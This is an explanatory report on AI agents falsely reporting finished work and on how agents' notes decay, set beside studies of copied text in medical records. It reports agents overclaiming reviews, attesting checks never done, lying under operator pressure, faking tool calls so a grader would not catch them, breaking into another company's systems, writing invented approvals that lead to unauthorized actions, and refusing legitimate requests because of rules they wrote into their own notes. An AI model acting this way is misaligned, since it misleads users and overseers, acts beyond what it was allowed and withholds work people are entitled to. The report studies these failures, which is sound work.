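OpenAI also had both models redo the last step of 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitoring program flagged minor misbehavior, a category that includes overclaiming, in 13.6% of Astra's attempts and 19.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. However, Astra showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that recognizes a test may be more careful than usual.

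Results for Anthropic's models vary widely between tests. According to Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency that read the system card for Claude Fable 5, the model wrote a dishonest summary of coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. In Anthropic's test, the model summarizes a prepared session whose text already shows the failures. In OverclaimBench, the agent had to notice that some files had never appeared in its transcript. Missing material may be harder to report than visible failures, just as the AI reviewers of clinical notes had more trouble with missing facts than with altered ones.

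Anthropic's accounts of everyday use also describe models making false reports. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the company's review of 886 internal sessions, describes the model skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi found fabrication and skipped checks among Anthropic's examples of an earlier model falling short of a human researcher. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 mentions "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. None of these descriptions includes a rate that would show whether newer models do these things less often.

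### Why would an agent overclaim?

Companies train agents partly by rewarding them for completed tasks. Smyth and colleagues suggest that one way this could lead to false reports is that graders may reward overclaiming because they can't tell finished work from a convincing description of it. OpenAI has given this explanation for the false claims of an earlier model, o3.

Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported. Training would then never have included false reports of finished work, and a gap between report and work would appear only when a user assigned something long and tedious. OverclaimBench can't distinguish between these explanations, because it studied finished models and did not vary how they were trained.

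Rewarding models for admitting failure has had limited success. OpenAI did this during training with impossible tasks, but the three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench, which were released after that change, still wrote misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Models that learn to admit a task is impossible may not also learn to admit that they skipped part of a task they could have done.

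If graders do reward convincing descriptions, the incentive resembles the old American billing rules, under which extra words were also cheaper than extra work.

### Attestations by agents

Some agents in the proof review wrote statements much like a supervising doctor's attestation. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one proof with a faulty step and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it wrote that it had checked the argument line by line and that every step had a justification. The file gave a justification for every step except the faulty one.

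The model also restated that step correctly, as it appears in the standard textbook argument, without mentioning any change. The researchers suspect that it recognized a familiar proof and described the usual version. This resembles the template's "No leg swelling" in Mrs. Hale's note. But a template gives every doctor the same words, which a reader can learn to distrust, while a model can write a new and specific account of a check that never happened.

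Someone could also instruct an agent to sign for work that nobody did. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, was less honest under pressure than Anthropic's other recent models and more often lied when an operator told it to. A company could therefore have an agent write a compliance statement for each file in seconds, but the statements would not be evidence that anyone had done the work.

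### Why the percentages can't be set side by side

The 80.4% can't be compared directly with the 46.8% of documented examinations that Berdahl and colleagues could not confirm in emergency doctors' notes, so it doesn't show that agents are less honest than doctors. The 80.4% leaves out every run in which the agent touched all the files. Of all 1,140 runs, 54.6% ended in a misleading report. Berdahl and colleagues also counted individual statements, many of which can appear in one note, while Smyth and colleagues gave each report a single verdict. Yang and colleagues' 37% is also a share of whole reports, and one false claim among six was enough for a report to be counted.

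The tasks also differ. Smyth and colleagues designed theirs to be long and tedious, while the doctors were seeing ordinary patients and knew that someone was watching. Nobody has asked people to review the OverclaimBench folders and report on what they read.

A more reliable difference is that agents leave a transcript, whereas Berdahl and colleagues had to put observers in the room. Even with transcripts, Smyth and colleagues could establish that a line had reached an agent, but not that the agent had used it. Yang and colleagues had to leave 56 of 395 disputed claims unclassified because the records did not establish what state the work was in.

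Agents may also be able to tamper with their transcripts, which are a sound check on an agent's report only if the agent cannot write to them. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which tests AI models. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents expected a grader to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways to alter them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

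## What happens when agents write new notes from their own old notes?

Agents that work from notes learn more slowly than an agent that remembers everything, mostly because each note is based on the previous note instead of the original record. In an experiment with six models, chains of agents lost 19% to 48% of what a single agent gained from its full history. Old notes can also contain outdated instructions, mistakes and approvals that nobody gave, and later agents often act on them. Nearly all of this evidence comes from artificial tasks, so it is more useful for understanding how notes go wrong than for estimating how often they do in everyday work.

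### Why agents keep notes

An agent that works for hours produces more text than fits in its context window, the amount a model can read at once, and models tend to reason less well as the text gets longer. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI therefore use compaction, which replaces the transcript in the context window with a summary. The full transcript often stays in storage, but the model works only from the summary, much as a new agent works from a handoff note.

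When the context window fills again, the model summarizes the first summary together with the work done since. Each later summary is made the same way, so the tenth summary's only information about the start of the job has passed through nine earlier ones. *CliffCompaction* (2026) calls the result "a summary of summaries" and proposes summarizing only the latest stretch of work and discarding the old summary. That avoids repeated rewriting, but earlier facts survive only if they appear in the agent's later work.

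An agent could instead summarize the full transcript every time, but this is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues give the example of an 800,000-token transcript and a 100,000-token summary. With Claude Fable 5, that summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes to write. Once the transcript outgrows the model's context window, the model can't read it all at once.

### Two ways for a note to decay

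Suppose some test orders fail at checkout in the online shop from the earlier example. The fault appears when a customer goes back a page, but nobody knows that yet. Three agents investigate in turn, and each writes its note from the previous one.

| Note | On the failed orders | On the tax rates |
|---|---|---|
| First | "A Norwegian order failed after I went back to change the address" | "Tax rates are in rates.csv" |
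| Second | "Orders from Norway and Chile failed" | "Tax rates are in rates.csv" |
| Third | "Some foreign orders fail" | "Tax rates are in rates.csv" |

Meanwhile, a colleague moves the tax rates to a database. The line about them hasn't changed, so it is now out of date, as happens with copied text in a health record.

The account of the failed orders has degraded differently. Every version is true, but evidence was lost as the wording changed, so a fourth agent that sees a domestic order fail after someone goes back a page will have no reason to connect it with the earlier failures.

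The two problems also need different remedies. The fourth agent should look for the tax rates in the current program, because the old transcripts would only confirm the outdated location. It must read the old transcripts or repeat the tests to learn about going back a page.

### Passing notes about unfamiliar worlds

Liu measured how much a chain of agents loses by passing on notes, using 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In each round, an agent reads a screen of text, types up to five short actions and reads the result, repeating this until it reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a rule that ends the round. Nobody tells the agent the goal. Its score is the number of marks it reaches, from 0 to 5.

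In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show the correct dial settings. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are set correctly and the agent has made one further move first. If the agent does not complete the operation within three moves of starting it, everything stops.

The rules of a world stay the same from round to round, but the layout and starting values change, so the next agent can use a statement of the rules but not a list of winning moves. One model reached the goal in 0.6% of rounds without any information and in 95.8% with a note from the world's designer. That note stated all the rules in at most 300 characters, or about 50 words.

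Liu then compared two ways of playing eight rounds. In one, a single agent played all eight and kept its whole history. In the other, a chain of eight agents played one round each, and each left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. Both had the same starting situations in the same order. The table gives average scores, taken over the last four rounds for the chain and the single agent.

| Model | No information | Chain with notes | Single agent with full history | Told the rules | Share of the gain lost |
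|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% |

GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, gained 2.45 marks from its full history (4.41 minus 1.96). Its chain fell short by 0.64 marks, or 26% of that gain. The chains still did better than agents with no information, and on average they kept improving until the last round. For four of the models, a chain of eight agents finished with about the same score as a single agent had after four rounds. For the other two, the chain's final score matched a single agent's after two and a half to three rounds.

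### Most of the loss came from repeated summaries

A chain differs from a single agent in three ways. The agent changes every round, the note is short, and its writer knows the earlier rounds only from the previous note. Liu used two more kinds of chain to separate the effects of these differences. In one, each new agent received the full record of all earlier rounds. In the other, each new agent received a 300-character note whose writer could read the full record first.

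These chains cost several times more to run, so the complete comparison covers only three models, each on the ten worlds where its loss was largest. These are the results for GPT-6.1 Sol:

| What the playing agent had | What the note's writer could read | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The full record | 3.47 |
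| The full record | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own full history | No note | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had played every round. Compressing the record once lowered the score by 0.82 marks. Writing each note from the previous one lowered it by another 1.82, or 70% of the total loss of 2.59. This repeated compression accounted for 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, which was also worse at summarizing a full record.

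These percentages may be a little high. Liu chose the worlds because the chains had done badly there, and some of those bad results were probably due to chance. On all 56 worlds, letting the writer read the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that GPT-6.1 Sol had lost, or about 61%.

Asking for a better note helped much less than giving the writer better evidence. On its ten worst worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 with the ordinary request, 1.98 when asked to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when asked for a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. At 1,500 characters, the score was 3.83 without added instructions and 3.49 when the writer was asked to mark what it had verified and record what it could not explain. The extra length made a large difference, probably because a longer note has room for observations that nobody can explain yet.

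The notes suggest why the instructions failed. In GPT-6.1 Sol's chains, a fact that was right in one note was still right in the next 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. The notes stated 30% of the facts correctly after the first round and 50% by the fifth, then stopped improving. In worlds that a single agent could solve within two rounds, the chains lost almost nothing. In worlds that took longer, no agent in the chain had seen enough to work out the rule or could know which of its observations a later agent would need.

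Chains of people did better in the earlier experiment that inspired this one, learning about as fast as individuals. But each person played two rounds of a video game, while each of Liu's agents played only one round and faced a new layout every time.

### Permissions that grow in the notes

An agent's notes often record what it is allowed to do as well as what it has learned. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, tested whether such permissions survive repeated updates to the notes. Seven models kept notes on invented histories from purchasing, cybersecurity and finance, in which managers granted, changed and withdrew permissions. Another model then received a request and had to rely on the notes alone.

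In one case, a buyer had permission to order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000. A manager later limited this to lunches. Then a purchasing database, which could not grant permission, listed the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The model added refreshments to the permission in its notes, and an unauthorized $6,000 order went through.

The table shows how often the acting model carried out requests that it should have refused.

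| How the model kept its notes | Free text | Structured records |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote them once, from the full history | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Updated the old notes with each new batch of events | 14.9% | 27.7% |
| Same, but rebuilt them from the full history every three batches | Not tested | 4.3% |

Both kinds of decay occur here, since the permissions changed while the model was rewriting its notes. The structured records did worst when updated, so structure alone did not protect them. Some updates failed the format checks, so the records still listed permissions that had been withdrawn.

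Rebuilding the notes helped only until the next misleading message. In one purchasing test, models that rebuilt their notes after the last misleading message allowed 2.5% of unauthorized requests. When two ordinary updates followed the rebuild, they allowed 48.1%.

The notes were the cause. When structured records wrongly contained a permission, the acting model used it in 99.0% of trials. After Cerruti and colleagues corrected the records and repeated the same requests, the model used the permission in one of 390 trials.

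The models were also more likely to treat a superseded permission as current when it was mentioned again. With no later mentions, they wrongly recorded 0.5% of unauthorized requests as authorized. The rate was 17.5% with two later mentions and 13.4% with four. A clinician who finds the same outdated diagnosis in several notes can also mistake it for a current one.

An agent's own log can have this effect too. Cerruti and colleagues added a line to the history after each decision and had the models update their notes from it. The models created 171 permission records based only on these lines, compared with four when the added lines had no content. The main harm was that the agents refused legitimate requests. The share they carried out fell by 14.3 percentage points, while unauthorized actions rose by less than three points.

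### Instructions that used to work

An accurate, unaltered note becomes a problem when the thing it describes changes. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, had agents complete a task with a calendar, task list or mail service and then changed one detail of the service without announcing it. For example, the field for a meeting's participants changed from "attendees" to "guests". An agent that had used the old version wrote "attendees" again, although it had the current definition, which listed "guests". The service accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and stored a meeting with no participants. The agent told the user that the event was scheduled.

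| Success on the final task | No experience | Experience with the current version | Experience with the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete documentation | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| Documentation that omits what a number means | 63% | 100% | 23% |

Valid experience helped agents when the documentation was incomplete, just as a copied allergy record helps the next doctor. Agents with outdated experience did worse than agents with none. With complete documentation, the agents reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs. At most 6% of experienced agents looked anything up before acting, whether or not their experience was still valid. In the staleness model, that corresponds to a very low chance of rechecking.

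More practice with the old version made agents less successful, with their success rate falling from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. Agents that kept their experience in a memory file did somewhat better than those that could still see the earlier conversation, but 60% to 73% of the files contained the outdated field or value.

Telling the agents that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. Telling them to read back the stored result and correct any mismatch raised it to 91% with complete documentation, and from 23% to 69% with incomplete documentation. The agents still made the outdated request first, but then they saw what the calendar contained, much as a clinician might examine the patient instead of rereading yesterday's note. The check more than doubled the number of model calls.

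Agents can also learn from their history to check their work. When Xu and colleagues wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step that read back the result, 84% of agents copied that step and 88% succeeded despite the outdated instructions.

The services were built to accept outdated requests silently, while many real services would return an error that alerts the agent. But Xu and colleagues cite tests of five services in commercial use, four of which ignored an unknown field without returning an error.

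### Proposals that become agreements

A note can also be wrong when the agent first writes it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that remember earlier conversations. In a typical case, the assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches without asking first. One user agrees, while another changes the subject. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it for the first user and ask the second.

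Two complete assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, mostly lost this distinction when they wrote to memory. Across two underlying models, 86% to 100% of the ignored proposals in memory appeared as confirmed information or facts about the user. These percentages exclude ignored proposals that the assistants never stored. Turning memory on increased how often the assistants acted on ignored proposals, by 11 to 14 percentage points with one model and 4 to 6 with the other.

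These entries resemble attestations that nobody made. A user who later inspects the memory will find what looks like her own instruction, and nothing will show that the assistant came up with it.

Better notes would solve only part of the problem. Even with the complete conversations, a Qwen model acted correctly in both versions of a case only 14% of the time. Real conversations are also less clear-cut than those in the test. In a collection of ChatGPT conversations, Chen and colleagues found that users ignored 24.3% of the assistant's proposals and accepted 41.3% only implicitly, so an assistant will sometimes have to guess whether the user has agreed.

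### Mistakes that become examples

Some agents store each finished task with its result and use the most similar ones as examples for later tasks. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three such agents. One answers questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent followed the stored answer, even if it was wrong. The agent could then store its new wrong answer and be misled by it in later tasks.

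| What the agent added to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, only the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that stored nothing new on two of the tasks, and about the same on the third. The strict check worked best, but it relied on an answer key, which Xiong and colleagues used as a stand-in for careful human review. The check by a language model helped a lot with hospital records but did not stop performance from declining on the driving task. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a model far weaker than today's, so newer agents may copy fewer obvious mistakes.

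### Can a later model repair bad notes?

If an early note left something out, a better model can restore it only from another source. Goyal and Ray (2026) tested this in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* with two small models, Llama and Qwen, and 48 invented work histories. Each model wrote notes on every history, and both models then answered 160 questions about it.

With the full history, Llama answered 71% of the questions correctly and Qwen 91%. With their own notes, Llama answered 38% correctly and Qwen 47%. When they exchanged notes, Llama improved to 48% and Qwen fell to 34%, so accuracy depended more on which model wrote the notes than on whether the reader was familiar with their style. About 80% of the accuracy lost with notes came from the writing stage.

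Goyal and Ray then asked each model to improve the notes it had inherited until it reached 90% of the accuracy it achieved with its own notes. No model reached that target on any of the 48 histories using the inherited notes alone. With the original history, Qwen reached it on 34 of the 48. Llama still reached it on none, because it hit its output limit before finishing. Keeping the original record therefore helps only if the next model can process it.

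A structured database did much better than notes, with 85% accuracy for Llama and 99% for Qwen, whichever model had filled it in. But the researchers had designed its fields around the kinds of facts in the invented histories. Liu's agents gained little from a ledger because nobody had told them which facts would matter. So a form is most useful when its designer knows what later readers will need.

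### How far do these results apply to working logs?

The artificial tasks are good evidence about causes because Liu knew every rule of every world, and so could check exactly what a note had left out and change only what its writer could read. Liu does not claim that the size of the loss carries over to software engineering, and the tasks are poor evidence about rates. A real summary can be thousands of words long, and a coding agent can reopen a file or repeat a test that its notes describe badly, though it can't recover the reason for a decision that way unless somebody wrote it down.

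Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a case in which an agent lost such a decision. The case came from a coding session that they had not designed for the experiment, though another AI played the user. The user wanted text copied with the mouse to come out without stray line breaks. The agent found a way to modify the program's own copy function and decided to use it, but its context window filled up before it had written any code. After compaction, the agent built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the approach it had chosen was impossible.

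The researchers restarted the session many times from just before the compaction and changed only how the software shortened the history.

| What the agent continued from | Runs that kept the original plan |
|---|---|
| The full history | 15 of 15 |
| All its messages word for word, with tool calls shortened | 24 of 35 |
| A summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |
| A shortened digest of mostly recent work | 12 of 35 |

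In most runs, the agent lost the plan after a single summary. In a further test with GPT-6.1 Terra, the agent kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs with a version of the word-for-word record and in none of 20 with a summary. Every summary described the unfinished work as a completed investigation that had found no way to modify the copy function. However, Woolford and Suzuki designed the word-for-word method themselves, and they chose this session because compaction had already gone wrong in it. The results therefore don't show how often an agent loses its plan in an ordinary session.

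In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) tested two small models that summarized their own work partway through invented tasks and continued from the summary. In a set of new tasks, 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's included a restriction that did not exist, while 0.1% and 1.3% included an approval that had not been given. These rates are probably underestimates, because the AI reviewers read only summaries that a simple program had flagged.

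In one example, a manager named Ben Mehta approved a change and then withdrew his approval, but the summary said he had approved it on one condition. The next agent made the change in two of four runs, and in none when Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral text. Across two sets of such cases, this replacement cut unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, though Chu decided to combine the sets only after seeing the results. A planned test found no clear effect from removing invented restrictions.

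Chu also cites figures from OpenAI's training runs, where 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's were flagged for telling the next agent to hide failures or invent missing data. Training rewards can encourage this behavior, so rates in everyday use may differ.

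## Which documentation controls worked in medicine?

Hospital templates that import less data have shortened doctors' notes, in one case by 45%, and feedback has led doctors to record things they used to leave out. Far fewer studies have checked whether notes became more accurate. The clearest gain in accuracy was in a small Australian study in which pharmacists, rather than doctors, compiled patients' drug histories. A Taiwanese hospital had fewer readmissions after it blocked heavily copied notes, but its data don't show that the block was the reason.

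The length of notes, their accuracy and patients' health can all change separately. Suppose Mrs. Hale's hospital stops importing every blood result into her Wednesday note. The note becomes much shorter, but it still includes the outdated line that the surgeons are operating "today". If the resident corrects that line instead, the note becomes more accurate but no shorter. Neither change necessarily affects Mrs. Hale's health, because everyone at her bedside can see that she has had her operation.

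### Blocking copied notes

In July 2016, Tri-Service General Hospital in Taipei introduced an unusually strict control on copying. Its software compared each progress note with earlier documents and did not save the note if it was more than 70% similar to them. In *Restricted use of copy and paste in electronic health records*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) examined the hospital's records from 2016 through 2018, including 167,736 discharge notes.

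| Period | Copied text | Readmitted for the same disease within 14 days | Discharge summaries finished within three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2016, before the block | 35.7% | 3.46% | 93.7% |
| July 2016 to May 2017, copying falling | 26.6% | 2.68% | 90.6% |
| June to September 2017, copying rising | 22.8% | 0.86% | 91.8% |
| September 2017 to December 2018, copying declining slowly | 21.8% | 0.81% | 92.6% |

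Copying clearly fell, but it had already been falling by about 2.1% of its level each month before the block, while the hospital was preparing its staff. If it had continued to fall at that rate, it would have reached about 21% by the middle of the last period, close to the actual average of 21.8%. Six months of data are too few to predict the next two years, so the block may still have helped, but the study can't separate its effect from that of the teaching and attention around it.

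The evidence on readmissions is weaker still. Cheng and colleagues report a relative risk of 1.105 (95% confidence interval 1.064 to 1.147) for the link between copying and readmission, not for the effect of the block. In months when doctors copied more, more patients tended to return the month after. The paper doesn't specify the increase in copying that this figure refers to, but if it is one percentage point of copied text, a 12-point drop in copying would correspond to a 70% drop in readmissions. It is hard to believe that less copying alone could achieve that. Two rates that both fall over three years will be correlated even if they fall for unrelated reasons.

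The timing also fits poorly. In the first 11 months of the block, the average share of copied text fell by 9.1 points and readmissions fell by 0.78 points. In the next period, that share was only 3.8 points lower and was climbing from month to month, yet readmissions fell by another 1.82 points. Something else probably changed in 2017, possibly the hospital's move to electronic medication notes for inpatients. The study had no other hospital for comparison. Average length of stay and the death rate hardly changed.

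Cheng and colleagues conclude that restrictions on copying "can lead to improvements in inpatient healthcare quality". Their data better support the narrower conclusion that a hospital can keep such restrictions in place for two and a half years with modest delays. The share of discharge summaries finished within three days dropped to 87.6% in May 2017 and then mostly recovered.

The study did not measure whether the notes became more accurate. It measured copying by comparing texts, so a doctor who pasted an old plan and reworded it enough to get past the filter would have counted as copying less. Nobody asked the doctors whether they did this. Even after two years, copying rose again when people were short of time or new to the hospital. It peaked in 2018 during the Chinese New Year holiday, when fewer staff were at work, and again in May, when new interns and residents arrived.

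Some American hospitals disabled copy and paste in their record software, but some physicians still found ways to copy, according to MDedge. NYU Langone Health in New York did not allow copy-forward for hospital patients, but by 2020 its progress notes still averaged 6,191 characters and its leaders were looking for ways to shorten them. A ban on copy-forward alone still lets text enter notes through templates, automatic imports and ordinary pasting.

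Santa Rosa Memorial Hospital in California restricts copying by section instead. Doctors there may not paste text into the main complaint, review of systems, physical examination, or assessment and plan, unless they can't get the information directly from the patient. Including the assessment and plan makes sense, since most of the errors in the Oregon intensive care notes were there. The hospital enforces the rule. One temporary doctor lost her privileges after repeated violations, and others had confidential meetings with the hospital's director of utilization management. But MDedge gives no figures on the hospital's notes before and after the policy.

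### Templates that import less

Templates have better evidence than bans. In *A Prescription for Note Bloat*, Kahn, Stewart and colleagues (2018) introduced a template at four American teaching hospitals, along with a lecture on good documentation. Instead of a full list of test results, the template had the words "I have reviewed all the labs from today. Pertinent labs include", followed by a blank space. It ended with a checklist of items such as discharge planning. The interns, doctors in their first year of training, could choose whether to use it.

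Teaching doctors graded 200 notes from autumn 2013 and 199 from the following spring, when interns used the template for 70% of them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, at three of the hospitals | 361 lines | 265 lines |
| Average time of signing, at three of the hospitals | 3:27 pm | 2:10 pm |
| Notes with only the relevant test results | 29% | 63% |
| Notes that mention discharge plans, goals or expected length of stay | 47% | 78% |
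| Average accuracy rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Notes copied from another physician's note | 14% | 5% (could be chance) |

Note length and signing time are objective measures, but the accuracy rating is an impression. The graders were taking part in the study and knew which notes were which. They also agreed poorly with one another (reliability for the total quality score was 0.14, where 1 is perfect). Unlike the Oregon reviewer, they did not check each statement against drug charts and orders.

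By spring the interns also had about six more months of experience, so Kahn and colleagues compared spring notes written with and without the template. Those written with it averaged 239 lines, compared with 326 for the others. This comparison removes the difference in season, but tidier interns may have been more likely to choose the template.

Results varied between hospitals. At the two that had designed the template, interns used it for at least 90% of notes, and notes became shorter and scored better. In San Diego, interns used it for only 21% of notes, and the average length did not fall. Many interns there routinely imported all the test results so that they could read from the note on ward rounds. In Iowa, interns used the template for 79% of notes, but neither the general rating nor any of the nine detailed quality scores improved significantly. Doctors may be more willing to use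 a template well if they helped to design it.

*Less Is More*, by Fish and Nguyen, describes a redesigned note template that a New York teaching hospital introduced in 2025, along with a teaching session for interns. The project compared the same months of two successive years, so both groups of interns were equally new to the job. The average note shrank from 6,718 to 6,515 characters, or 3%, and the share of copied-forward text fell from 49% to 45%. Both changes were small but statistically significant. A new template and a teaching session can therefore leave notes almost as long as before. Because this template differed from the one Kahn and colleagues studied, comparing the two results doesn't show how much of their effect came from the interns' experience.

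The largest reductions come from NYU Langone. *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* (2023) describes general medicine templates that import almost no patient data. Each section has links that open the relevant results in a panel beside the note, so the doctor can read them while typing only what matters. The links disappear when the doctor publishes the note. Before the launch in March 2021, the hospital assigned all 350 of its internal medicine clinicians a short online course. Physicians walked the wards to help during the first week.

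Progress and consultation notes written with the new templates were 45% shorter than the average note of the same type the previous November, and admission notes were 31% shorter. The template was used for 67% of progress notes. If the rest stayed as long as before, the average progress note shrank by about 30%. Residents, who write many of these notes, used the template for 59% of theirs, compared with 79% for attending physicians. The project had no comparison group and did not measure whether the notes were accurate or whether patients did better.

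It is also unclear how long such gains last. The NYU figures cover three months. Kahn and colleagues published their results almost four years after they introduced their template. By then, some residents still used it and others didn't, said Neveen El-Farra, a co-author. She thought the hospital needed "a refresh" and should teach the template to each new group of interns, according to Health Data Management's *Best practices, template improve EHR documentation quality*. Teaching hospitals replace many of their note writers every year, so the effect of any control that depends on a lecture will fade unless the lecture is repeated.

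### Why some templates lengthen notes

Templates supplied more than half of the text in the Oregon clinic notes that Rule and colleagues studied, but a template could still be a remedy if it prompts the doctor to write about results instead of importing them. Suppose Mrs. Hale has 40 blood results on Wednesday. An importing template puts all 40 in the note unless the resident deletes some, and a tired resident leaves them in. A prompt adds none unless she types them, and she will probably write a short summary without the numbers, such as "white cells down, liver tests still raised".

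This also worked on paper. *Strategies for improving physician documentation in the emergency department* (Lorenzetti, Quan and colleagues, 2018) summarizes a 1995 British study in which junior doctors documented children's admissions on printed forms that had prompts for what to record but no prewritten text. With the forms, they recorded an average of 24 of 25 core details in 144 words, compared with 17.6 details in 184 words on blank paper.

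A form can also draw attention away from what it leaves out. With a Canadian template for head and spine injuries, doctors recorded more of the medical history and the times of events, but they recorded treatment plans less often.

A doctor can type a short code to insert one ready-made phrase, such as a normal lung examination, instead of pasting a whole earlier examination or typing the findings in full. Scott MacDonald recommends this in his PSNet commentary and cites research in which doctors who used such phrases tended to have shorter notes. The doctor has to choose each statement, but she can still insert normal lung findings without having listened to the lungs.

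Kahn and colleagues' prompt has a similar weakness. It puts the attestation "I have reviewed all the labs from today" in the note whether or not the intern looked at the results. The graders judged whether the notes contained the right results, not whether the interns had reviewed them all. A shorter note can therefore contain as many unsupported claims as a long one. Readers may also have to look elsewhere in the record for details, and this scattering of information discourages doctors from writing short notes.

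### Marking copied text and showing its source

If readers could see which words were copied and where they came from, they would know what to check. Some of the clinicians Corby and colleagues interviewed wanted copied passages to be visibly marked, and the best-known American recommendations include this measure.

The review by Tsou and colleagues was part of the work that led to these recommendations. The patient safety organization ECRI had convened a group of software vendors, clinicians, academics and safety experts, who met monthly for six months in 2015. They ranked possible solutions by feasibility, importance and impact, and in February 2016 they published four:

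- Make copied text easy to identify.
- Make its provenance readily available.
- Train staff to copy safely.
- Monitor how staff copy.

These are sensible suggestions from people who know the problem, but the group did not test whether any of them reduces errors. Tsou and colleagues also report that several organizations said their systems slowed significantly after they added a way to identify copied text, and that mixed fonts and colors could clutter the note. If half of a note were copied, half of it would be highlighted, including copied text that is still accurate.

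The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then studied copying with ECRI and the Army's medical research command. Healthcare Innovation's *NIST Testing Supports Safe Practice Recommendations for Copy-and-Paste in EHRs* (2017) reports that the results support two of ECRI's recommendations. But the evidence described in Health Data Management's *Copy-paste use in EHRs cited for safety concerns* consists of interviews with doctors and nurses who used the US military's record system. Interviews can reveal which mistakes clinicians worry about and what they want from the software, but not whether a clinician who sees highlighted text will notice that it is wrong.

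NIST also recommended prohibiting copying into blood bank systems, where text from the wrong patient could be fatal, and never letting anyone copy a date. The date rule would prevent an outdated "March 3" but not the "surgeons to operate today" in Mrs. Hale's note.

Another recommendation is for the software to confirm that the author has read and edited copied text. MacDonald points out that checking a pasted block can take more time and effort than documenting the current examination with other tools. A busy doctor asked to confirm that she has read three pages might click "yes" without reading them, which would add a false attestation to the record.

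The Oregon researchers' record software could already highlight copied text, so technology is no longer the main obstacle. But the reviewer who found errors in that text was looking for them and could check it against the rest of the chart. A useful trial would give ordinary clinicians notes with known errors, highlight the copied text for half the clinicians, and count how many errors each group caught.

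### Monitoring how much doctors copy

Hospitals can also monitor how much clinicians copy. Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system, includes copying statistics in the regular professional reviews that hospitals must carry out to stay accredited. *A Practical Approach for Monitoring the Use of Copy-Paste in Clinical Notes* (Vawdrey, Cauthorn and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and gives Geisinger's figures for 2020, when more than 4,100 clinicians wrote about 8.9 million notes.

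| Notes in 2020 | Notes with copied text | Share of all text that was copied |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, about 2.3 million | 42% | 19% |
| Clinic, about 6.6 million | 18% | 12% |

If notes with and without copying were equally long, about 45% of the text was copied in hospital notes that contained any copying, and about 67% in such clinic notes. So a minority of clinic notes may account for a lot of copying. Tsou and colleagues report a more extreme result from an older study of Veterans Affairs records, in which 4.2% of note authors did more than 80% of the copying of examinations. If that pattern is common, a hospital could greatly reduce copying by talking to a few doctors instead of restricting everybody.

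The abstract by Vawdrey and colleagues gives figures for only one year and doesn't compare copying or errors before and after the reviews began. The main risk is that the statistics identify the wrong people, because a doctor who copies a note and updates it carefully could have the same percentage of copied text as one who misses half the changes. In another small Veterans Affairs study that Tsou and colleagues summarize, nearly 90% of the copying included substantial edits, and clinicians carried only six of 372 notes forward without changes. Vawdrey and colleagues propose using the numbers to offer individual training, including to doctors who may copy too little, which seems safer than a fixed limit.

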